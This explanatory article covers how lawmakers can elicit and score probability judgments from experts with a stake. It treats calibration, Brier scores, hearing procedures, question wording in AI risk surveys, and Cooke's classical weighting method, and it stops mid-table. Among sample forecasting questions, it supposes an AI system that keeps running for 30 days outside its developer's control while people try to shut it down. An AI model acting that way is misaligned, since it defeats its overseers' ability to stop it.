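# How lawmakers should elicit and weigh probability judgments from interested experts

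## What a probability judgment is and how legislatures hear experts

Legislatures often have to decide about dangers for which there are no useful statistics, such as the failure of a new type of reactor, the collapse of an ice sheet, or a pandemic from an unknown virus. Lawmakers then depend on probability judgments, which are people's stated degrees of belief, from 0 to 100%, that a defined event will happen. The people best placed to give these judgments usually have a stake in the answer, because they build the technology, regulate it, campaign against it or depend on grants to study it. Artificial intelligence is a recent case, and the New York City Council held a hearing on it in October 2026.

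Lawmakers mostly learn what experts think through hearings, where committee members question invited witnesses in public. Risk analysts instead use structured expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining and combining probability judgments from several experts. Knowing what a probability judgment means makes it easier to see what each method can provide.

### Probability without a track record

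The most familiar kind of probability is a frequency, such as the share of houses insured last year that burned. Frequencies don't help with a first-ever event, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls the problem of the single case. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and a coin that is never tossed has no frequency at all. Richard von Mises, who defended the frequency view, accepted the consequence and held that the "probability of death" of one particular person has no meaning. On his view, a committee's question about the chance of a first accident at a new plant would be meaningless too.

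Treating probability as a degree of belief avoids this problem, provided somebody can measure the belief. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey comparing a degree of belief to a time interval, which has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it. A simple bet can do this. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. Someone who is 80% confident of rain and can buy the ticket for 70p expects to gain 0.8 × 30p − 0.2 × 70p = 10p, so she should buy. At 80p the expected gain is zero, and at any higher price she would do better to sell. Her break-even price is her degree of belief. The method doesn't require the event to have happened before, so it also works for a ticket that pays £1 if a given reactor melts down before 2040.

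The bet also shows why a person's probabilities have to fit together. Suppose a witness puts 10% on an accident from equipment failure and 10% on an accident from sabotage, treats the two as mutually exclusive, and then gives 15% for an accident from either. An opponent could buy the "either" ticket from her for 15p, sell her the two separate tickets for 10p each, and keep 5p whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they have proved that nobody can make one against a person whose probabilities obey the usual rules. A committee can use the idea without any bets by asking about the parts and the whole separately and checking whether the answers add up.

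Bets are an imperfect measure of a person's probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. His stake did not show how probable he thought that was, because he could never have spent the winnings. People can also bet insincerely to hide what they think. The usual fix is to ask what price a person considers fair for a bet, without anyone placing it. This solves the problem in the eclipse example, but it makes insincerity easier because people no longer risk losing money by answering falsely.

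Someone may also have no single fair price, only a range. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* makes this objection to the standard methods, which assume that subjective probabilities can capture what experts know. Decision theory shows that they may not. This is a good reason to let an expert answer "between 2 and 10%", but a weaker reason to ask for no numbers at all, because lawmakers still learn far more from a range than from no answer.

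### Calibration and the Brier score

A person's beliefs can be perfectly consistent with one another and still include 99.9% confidence in something false. Calibration ties beliefs to the world. It is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, ran this check at the US Weather Bureau on 85 rain forecasts. Where the forecast had been below 20%, rain fell 7% of the time. Where it had been 80% or more, rain fell only half the time. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more likely when the stated probability was higher, but the highest ones were much too confident. Anyone who knew this record could have corrected for the overconfidence.

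Calibration alone is a poor measure of quality, though. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Brier's better-known contribution is a score that also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. In the simple form now common for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Here are forecasts from two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, for four events.

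| Event | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | happened (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| B | did not (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| C | did not (0) | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| D | happened (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.08 | | 0.20 |

Ben was closer on three events out of four and still has the worse average, because squaring makes one confident miss expensive. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double these figures. On that scale ten real forecasts in his paper scored 0.19. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42.)

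The score has another property that matters more for testimony. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*. Her expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on what she says. She controls only (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest, at zero, when she states what she believes. If she believes 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 10%. A formula for scoring forecasts is called a proper scoring rule if forecasters expect their best score when they state their true belief. Many natural-looking formulas lack this property. If the score were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed 30% would expect 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for saying zero, so she would do better by denying the risk.

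Brier wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", and his rule does that for a weather bureau. In a legislature it has two weaknesses. First, it needs outcomes, which come slowly for rare dangers. If an event doesn't occur, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. That difference is negligible in any average, though a tenfold gap in risk could decide a vote. Analysts partly get around this with seed questions, which are questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Second, the rule works only on people who care about their score, and a witness whose company stands to lose a billion dollars may not mind a bad score ten years later.

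### Experts with a stake

An interested expert is someone with relevant knowledge whose money, career, reputation or cause stands to gain or lose from what lawmakers conclude. This definition is deliberately broad, so that it covers an engineer with shares in an affected company, a campaigner whose organization raises money by warning of a danger, and a professor whose reputation rests on having predicted that danger.

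In one philosophical model of trust in experts, you adopt an expert's probability as your own. If you regard the local forecaster as an expert on your weather and she gives rain a probability of 0.1, you do too. The model assumes that you can see her actual belief, but a committee hears only what a witness chooses to state, which may differ from what she believes if she has a stake in the outcome. Her stake may also have shifted the belief itself toward what suits her, even if she reports it honestly.

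In many fields, lawmakers who heard only from people with no stake would find few worth hearing. People learn how a reactor or a vaccine plant can fail largely through paid work designing, running or inspecting one. Firms hold the unpublished results of their own tests. Outsiders who spend years studying a danger usually do so because they already think it matters. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money if the program is authorized", a remark that the Congressional Research Service quotes in *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). He wanted Congress to have its own people who could check what those scientists said, and did not propose that committees stop hearing them. Disclosure rules partly help, because they let members see where some of the money comes from.

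### How a hearing works

Committees choose their witnesses with an outcome in mind. A staff checklist from the Congressional Research Service (2009), the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress, starts with a planning memo to the chair that covers possible witnesses, the expected result of the hearing and "political considerations". Staff then identify candidates and often interview them first. According to the Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), committees generally aim for a range of views but may invite only witnesses who share one view. Senators in the minority party can insist on at least one day with their own witnesses, but they seldom invoke the rule formally because the parties usually agree on the list. The House has a similar rule, though the chair still decides how the minority's witnesses will appear (Congressional Research Service,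 2025).

If one witness at a hearing puts a probability at 1% and another puts it at 50%, the committee cannot tell whether the field is split or whether staff sought out witnesses from its two extremes.

Witnesses submit written testimony beforehand, typically 24 to 72 hours ahead in the Senate. At the hearing, members make opening remarks, the chair introduces the witnesses, and each witness briefly summarizes the written statement. Members then ask questions, many of which staff have drafted. House rules guarantee every committee member five minutes with each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). A committee can also give chosen members more time, up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several committees set their own, some of them also five minutes. Members usually take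 turns by party and seniority or by order of arrival, so the next questioner may well change the subject. In five minutes, a member can get a probability from a witness, but the two rarely have time to agree on what event it refers to, by what date, and why it is not half or double.

After a hearing, senators often send witnesses further questions in writing, and committees can print the answers in the hearing record. This is probably the most promising part of the procedure for eliciting probabilities, because a committee could ask every witness the same carefully worded question and give them all time to think.

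Formal powers play a small role in most legislative hearings. Any senator may administer an oath, but according to a companion guide to testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2026), most committees rarely require one at these hearings; sworn testimony is more common at investigations and confirmations. Committees can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents, but most people gladly accept an invitation because it lets them publicize their views. An oath would do little to ensure that a witness states a probability honestly. Prosecutors can compare a false statement of fact with the fact, but they cannot easily show that a witness who said 5% believed 20%.

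In the British House of Commons, select committees, which examine government departments and policy, instead begin with a public call for written evidence that anyone may answer. They often pick witnesses from those who reply, or use oral sessions to fill gaps in the written evidence. The House's *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) says witnesses should not expect to show slides or, usually, to make opening statements. Committees rarely use their powers to summon people or take evidence on oath, though knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt of the House. A witness who cannot answer a question can offer to reply in writing later. An inquiry usually ends in a published report, to which the government should reply within two months. The open call gives committees a wider first sample of opinion than an invited panel can, but respondents select themselves, and those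 with a stake have the most reason to write.

### What structured elicitation does differently

Senators ask questions to clarify testimony, gather information, and build a public record for what they may do next. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines elicitation more narrowly, as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process" in their own field, often as probability distributions.

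*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a recent example of the procedure, which follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first receives the same risk model and background material, then estimates every parameter alone and writes down the reasons. The organizers collate the answers and identify the parameters on which the experts disagree most, and the group discusses them. Each expert then receives a summary of the discussion, revises their estimates, and may add comments.

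In this kind of elicitation, the organizers fix the questions in advance and ask every expert the same ones, whereas committee members at a hearing each ask their own. Experts commit to a first number before they hear their colleagues, while witnesses on a panel listen to one another. The elicitation produces two sets of estimates with reasons attached, so a reader can see which experts changed their estimates and why. A hearing transcript preserves every word but may contain no comparable figures. Feedback is also built into the elicitation, but at a hearing it depends on whether a member happens to ask one witness to respond to another.

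Morgan warns that elicitation is no cheap substitute for doing the science. His *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* adds that on some topics no experts have knowledge that supports a prediction, which a polished procedure can hide. Guidelines for elicitation also imply more evidence for their methods than exists. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (2021) reviewed the choices an organizer has to make and found a lack of empirical support for the recommendations on almost all of them. The case for elicitation is strongest when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, which sets out a seven-step procedure, calls it one of the only ways to pull scientific knowledge together in that situation.

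Unlike elicitation, a public hearing lets elected members press a witness on motives, opponents respond, and voters watch. A committee that wants both could have someone else collect the experts' probabilities first, then question the experts about them in public.

### Advisers inside the legislature

That somebody could be the legislature's own staff. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to identify the good and bad effects of new technology early. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. The law barred its director from any other employment, and let the office hire outside experts and set up temporary task forces. These powers seem sufficient for running a formal elicitation. The office produced about 750 assessments, papers and other documents, which laid out evidence and options without recommending a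 policy.

Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, during a wider push to shrink government. Critics said it duplicated other agencies' work, some of its reports were biased, and it worked too slowly for the legislative calendar. The complaint about speed would also apply to many elicitations. The office's annual budget had peaked at $21.3 million. Congress never repealed the law that set it up, so reviving it would mainly take money and new appointments to its boards.

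The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, took over part of the work. It produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science and technology team of 49 analysts, which it planned to expand to 140. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes background reports, usually faster and in less depth. *Science and Technology Policy Assessment*, a 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, recommended strengthening both bodies in these roles and adding a small advisory office. In Britain, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, impartial briefings on research for members of both Houses.

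Advisers of this kind can help even when there is no time for a full elicitation. They can draft the question so that every witness is asked about the same event, find experts outside the committee's usual contacts, and tell members which figures in the written testimony refer to different things.

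## Writing a question that has a checkable answer

When a committee member asks "How likely is a serious AI accident?", almost any witness can give a number. But one may be thinking of a hundred deaths by 2030 and another of a ruined power grid by 2100, so their numbers can't be compared. Staff who want comparable numbers have to settle the wording before anyone answers.

### The clairvoyant test

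The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a test for whether a question is precise enough. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future, but cannot guess what the questioner had in mind, could answer it immediately without asking for clarification. Morgan applies the test even to probabilities understood as personal degrees of belief, because people cannot hold a definite degree of belief in an undefined event.

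Even a clairvoyant could not answer "Will the new reactor have a serious accident?" without asking what counts as serious and by when. She could answer "Will the new reactor's core melt, even partly, before January 1, 2040?" as written. Everyone else needs a source for the answer, so the question should also say whose finding will settle it, such as the nuclear regulator's. It should state any conditions the witness is to assume, for example that the plant gets its license on time.

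Small details of wording can change the answer to a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them. A senator who remembered only "a 50% chance that a government restricts AI" would think the event had happened.

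Analysts can also misreport the answer to a clear question. The same institute once asked its panelists what percentage of them would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average expert expected 23% to choose it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had reported these answers as the probability of rapid progress. An expert could be sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid progress" and still think it almost impossible that most of the panel would. The institute later corrected its wording.

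### Asking what a law would change

When lawmakers vote on a bill, how much it would lower a risk matters more than how large the risk is. Suppose an alarmed witness puts the chance of a disaster by 2040 at 20% without the bill and 19% with it, while a calmer witness puts it at 3% without the bill and 1% with it. The calmer witness has made the stronger case for the bill, because by her estimates it lowers the risk by two percentage points instead of one.

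A witness's overall probability also depends on what she expects the legislature to do. Suppose she believes the risk is 12% without the bill and 4% with it, and gives the bill a 75% chance of passing. Her overall probability is 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 6%. A committee that hears only "6%" might decide the danger is too small to need a law, even though the figure is low partly because she expects the bill to pass.

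The remedy is a conditional question, which asks how likely an event is if something else happens. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, proposes replacing "How likely is Y?" with "How likely is Y if society goes down this or that policy path?" *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also recommends conditional questions, and says decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Pairs of conditional answers help show where the disagreement lies. If two witnesses give the same pair of answers but still disagree about the bill, they probably disagree about its costs or about how much safety is worth.

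Answers to conditional questions can mislead, though. Congress may be more likely to pass a safety law after a near-disaster, which would also suggest that the risk is higher. A witness could therefore honestly say that a disaster is more likely if the law passes than if it does not, even if she thinks the law would help. The question should ask her to suppose that Congress enacts the bill on a given date without any new incident prompting it.

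The same problem affects comparisons between scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked experts for the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A law that slowed AI down might not reduce the risk by eight percentage points. Progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be hard to improve, and that world could be safer for reasons no law can reproduce.

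The condition also has to be something a legislature could enact. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, first under "business as usual" and then with "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. Asking about both cases was better than asking for one overall number. But MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describes the mitigations only as pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by organizations and governments, so each expert could have pictured different ones. Catastrophic harm could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or a collapse of democratic norms, so it includes losses on the scale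 of Hurricane Katrina's, which exceeded $100 billion.

### Breaking a risk into steps

Some questions are too big to answer well in one go. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* splits the risk of cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful one. Take an invented case in which 50 groups each attack power plants four times a year. They get into the network in 20% of attempts, and in 10% of those cases they go on to shut the plant down, at a cost of $30 million. The expected damage is:

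50 × 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $30 million = $120 million a year

A witness who thinks the true figure is $1.2 billion now has to say which input is too low. A committee can ask whoever knows each step best, and can see that a bill that halves the chance of getting in would save about $60 million a year.

The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The 10% must be the chance of a shutdown for groups that have already got in, who are probably more skilled than the average attacker. People often forget this and treat the steps as independent, as if the outcome of one did not change the probability of the others.

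The resulting error can be very large. Suppose a plant has three safeguards and each fails in 10% of emergencies. If they are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of emergencies. Now suppose one emergency in ten involves a power cut, and each safeguard fails 82% of the time during a power cut and 2% of the time otherwise. Each still fails in 10% of emergencies, but all three fail together in about 5.5%, 55 times as often. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes this criticism of a model with four layers of protection against an AI catastrophe. If some layers depend on others, there might really be only two layers.

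Dependence also affects what a committee should conclude from a first accident. Howard used nuclear power to show that one plant's failure can sharply raise the probability of failure at a similar plant. In a simple version with invented numbers, an analyst is 99% sure that a reactor design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, but sees a 1% chance that a hidden flaw raises the risk to 1 in 100. Her overall estimate for any one plant is about 1 in 5,000 per year. If one fails, the hidden flaw becomes about as likely as not, and her estimate for another plant of the same design rises to about 1 in 200.

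An interested expert can make a danger look small by adding steps and assuming they are independent. Twenty steps that each seem 95% certain multiply to 36%. For the whole chain to have a 90% chance, the steps would have to average about 99.5% each, and few people are comfortable giving figures that high. *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* treats such a result as a clue that the steps aren't independent and that the breakdown was poorly chosen. A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster, so a committee should ask what other routes there are.

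Assuming independence can exaggerate a risk too. If ten data centers each have a 5% chance of failing, independence implies a 40% chance that at least one fails. If they all run the same software and would fail together, that chance is only 5%. In either case, lawmakers can usefully ask the witness, "What single cause could make several of these fail at once?"

### How much the wording moves the answer

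Experts can give very different answers to questions that seem nearly the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those contacted. The survey asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked another 774 when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

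The forecasts for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, even though an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only what was feasible.

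Another change of format had a smaller but still large effect. Some researchers estimated the probability that machines would master every task by certain years, and others estimated the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

The survey used several wordings to ask about extinction. Every respondent received a general question about the long-run impact of machines that can do every task, and one of three more direct questions.

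| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

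Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But the researchers who answered about loss of control gave higher figures. The medians of 5% and 10% are weak evidence of a difference because people tend to round to those numbers, but the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance alone. Naming a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. The general question had the lowest mean, perhaps because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, including good ones.

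These answers are now three years old. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer ones in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) covers only the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In January 2026, the blog of AI Impacts, Grace's organization, listed no newer results.

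The most extreme wording effect comes from a survey of the public run alongside the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. The organizers asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails and a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in X in "1 in X". The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure is 600,000 times lower than the 2% from the first survey.

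The organizers introduced the odds format and the examples together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't show which answer was closer to what people believed. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question and took their sense of scale from the form. Experts with settled views would probably be swayed less, but that is a guess. Even an effect one-hundredth as large would turn 5% into less than 1 in 100,000.

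Researchers with thousands of respondents can give different wordings to random groups and measure the effect. A committee with five witnesses can instead ask each of them for the probability both as a percentage and as "1 in N", then have them reconcile the answers. For example, a member could ask, "You said 2%, which is 1 in 50. Is that what you mean?" *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends using more than one format when presenting a risk, and doing so would also help when asking about one. For very small risks, Morris suggests asking whether the danger is more or less likely than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

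### Rewriting "What is your p(doom)?"

People in AI use p(doom) as shorthand for their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some mean human extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Elon Musk has said around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10 to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20%, though Hinton called such numbers a gut feeling. These figures may refer to different events by different dates, so their similarity may not mean that the three men agree.

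Suppose that in January 2027 a US committee is considering a bill that requires independent safety tests before a company releases a highly capable AI model. It could replace the p(doom) question with these five:

1. What is the probability that, before January 1, 2051, AI causes a catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than 10% of everyone living when those five years began? Answer (a) supposing that Congress enacts and funds this bill on July 1, 2027, and (b) supposing that Congress requires no such tests before 2036.
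2. What is the probability that, before January 1, 2036, an AI system keeps running without permission for at least 30 days on computers outside its developer's control, while the developer or a government tries to shut it down? A US government agency must confirm it. Answer under (a) and (b).
3. What is the probability that, before January 1, 2029, a single event kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage, and an official investigation finds by the end of 2029 that it would not have happened without an AI system?
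4. What is the probability that the FBI reports more than $35 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2027?
5. The research organization METR measures how long a software task, in human working time, AI can complete. What is the probability that, before January 1, 2029, its highest published figure is at least four times the highest it had published by January 1, 2027? If METR stops publishing, the question is void.

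The thresholds for mass death and for the smaller disaster follow the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, so the committee could compare its witnesses with a larger panel. The median expert in that survey gave a 62% chance of a disaster on the smaller scale by 2050. The $35 billion threshold for cybercrime falls between two of the panel's forecasts. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. If it is rapid, the forecasts were $31 billion and $50 billion. The institute also used METR's measure in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. For the question that uses this measure, a multiple of the latest figure is safer than a fixed number of hours, which AI might pass before the witnesses reply.

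The questions on cybercrime and METR's measure can be scored within two years. The one on a smaller disaster allows an extra year for investigators to finish. All three are unconditional because the bill could hardly affect the outcomes in time. For the two long-run questions, at most one of conditions (a) and (b) will come true, so the answer under the other condition can never be checked. The list also omits the kind of doom in which people gradually hand over control, without any single event that could be dated. A committee that worries about this should ask witnesses to describe it rather than include it in a probability for something else.

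Accurate near-term forecasts don't necessarily show who is right about the long run. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that useful stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. According to Morris, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament agreed on many short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were meant to help predict. Where the two groups agreed on a short-run question, its outcome could not show which group was right about the risks.

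A committee can check for this by asking each witness how a near-term result would change her long-run answer. Suppose a witness thinks METR's figure has a 40% chance of quadrupling. She puts the probability of the catastrophe without the bill at 5% if the figure quadruples and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall answer under (b) should be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%. If she told the committee 10%, at least one of her numbers is wrong, and a member can ask her which. If she would say 10% whatever METR reports, she is treating the measure as irrelevant to the catastrophe, and the committee should ask what evidence would change her answer.

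## Cooke's classical method: testing experts and weighting their answers

There is little evidence that committee members should trust the witness with the most impressive career when witnesses' estimates differ, though they may well do so. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) cites a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of one another rose with years of experience and publications, but not with performance on questions that had known answers. In 1988, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues had proposed testing experts and weighting their answers by the results.

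In the classical method, named by analogy with classical hypothesis testing, each expert answers two sets of questions in the same form. The target questions cover what the committee needs to know, and the seed questions have answers the analyst can check. An expert's performance on the seed questions determines the weight given to her answers to the target questions. Analysts have used the method on food poisoning, air safety and nuclear accidents, and it supported decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during an eruption that began in 1995.

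### Choosing the seed questions

A seed question should call for the same kind of reasoning as the target questions. Asking for the population of Venice would be a poor choice for almost any panel. Colson and Cooke explain that experts do no better than other people on such almanac questions, and that their scores on them don't predict how well they do in their own field.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives a better example from a food-safety panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The question was how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested for salmonella in 2016 were positive. The answer was 200. Hardly anyone would remember that figure, but a specialist should be able to give a sensible range.

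According to Hanea and Nane's *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (2021), the best seeds are predictions in the targets' own field that come due soon after the experts answer. An analyst might ask a panel in November about vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. Unpublished past data from the same field, or predictions from a neighboring one, are acceptable. Past data from a neighboring field are a last resort, though sometimes nothing else exists. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently reached. The analysts wrote seeds about the same parasite in a different oyster, and about a related parasite in the same oyster.

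Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, based on experience rather than formal studies. On a short test, a worse expert can outscore a better one by luck. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculated how often this happens when one expert is perfectly calibrated and the other's "90%" ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher calibration score 24% of the time with five seed questions and 14% with ten.

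### Scoring the answers

For each question, an expert gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle, and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. For the ground beef, she might say 50, 180 and 600. Her three values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

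Once the true answers are in, the analyst counts how many fell into each range and divides by the number of seeds, *N*, to get the observed shares, *s*. The calibration score is:

*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ))

The sum runs over the four ranges, and an empty range adds nothing. The sum is zero if the observed shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, 2*N* times the sum roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. *C* is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much divergence by chance.

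Consider three invented experts, Carla, Erin and Dev, who each answer ten seeds. Of the ten true answers, one falls below Carla's lowest value, four in each of her middle ranges, and one above her highest value. Her statistic is:

20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89

This gives her a *C* of 0.83, the highest possible with ten seeds, since ten answers cannot split into 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. For Erin, the true answers fall (2, 3, 3, 2), so four of the ten lie outside her 90% ranges. Her statistic is 6.2 and her *C* is 0.10. For Dev, they fall (4, 1, 2, 3), so seven lie outside his ranges. His statistic is 21.1 and his *C* is 0.0001.

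A *C* of 0.83 does not mean that Carla has an 83% chance of being right, and moderate differences in *C* mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical answers, except that one of them gets four middle values exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the rule counts a true value equal to the expert's middle value as falling in the range below it. A quirk like this could not explain the gap between 0.83 and 0.0001.

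The Brier score from the first section grades each answer separately, whereas *C* grades the whole set. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary rain forecasters who give the same mix of probabilities, from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it rains 1% of the time, and when he gives one above 50%, it rains 99% of the time. The second gets the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.17, although his percentages are badly wrong. Nane and Cooke consider this a flaw in the Brier score. Someone who had followed him for years might disagree, since he is much better at telling wet days from dry ones. But a committee that hears a witness once has to take the stated percentages at face value, so it has more reason to care about calibration.

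### From scores to weights

*C* alone would reward vagueness. An expert could give ranges so wide that they caught every true answer, and if those answers split evenly around the middle values, the expert would still score 0.55. The method therefore adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For one question it is:

*I* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the share of all plausible values that range *i* takes up. The analyst usually counts every value from the lowest figure any expert gave to the highest as plausible, extends that span to include the true answer if necessary, and adds 10% at each end. For a percentage, the span can be 0 to 100. On that scale, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 has *r* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) and an information score of 0.55. Answering 40, 50 and 60 would raise the score to 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's scores over the seeds.

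An expert's weight before scaling is:

*w* = *C* × *I* if *C* is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 100%. Here are the three experts again, with invented information scores and no cut-off yet.

| Expert | True answers in each range | *C* | *I* | *C* × *I* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
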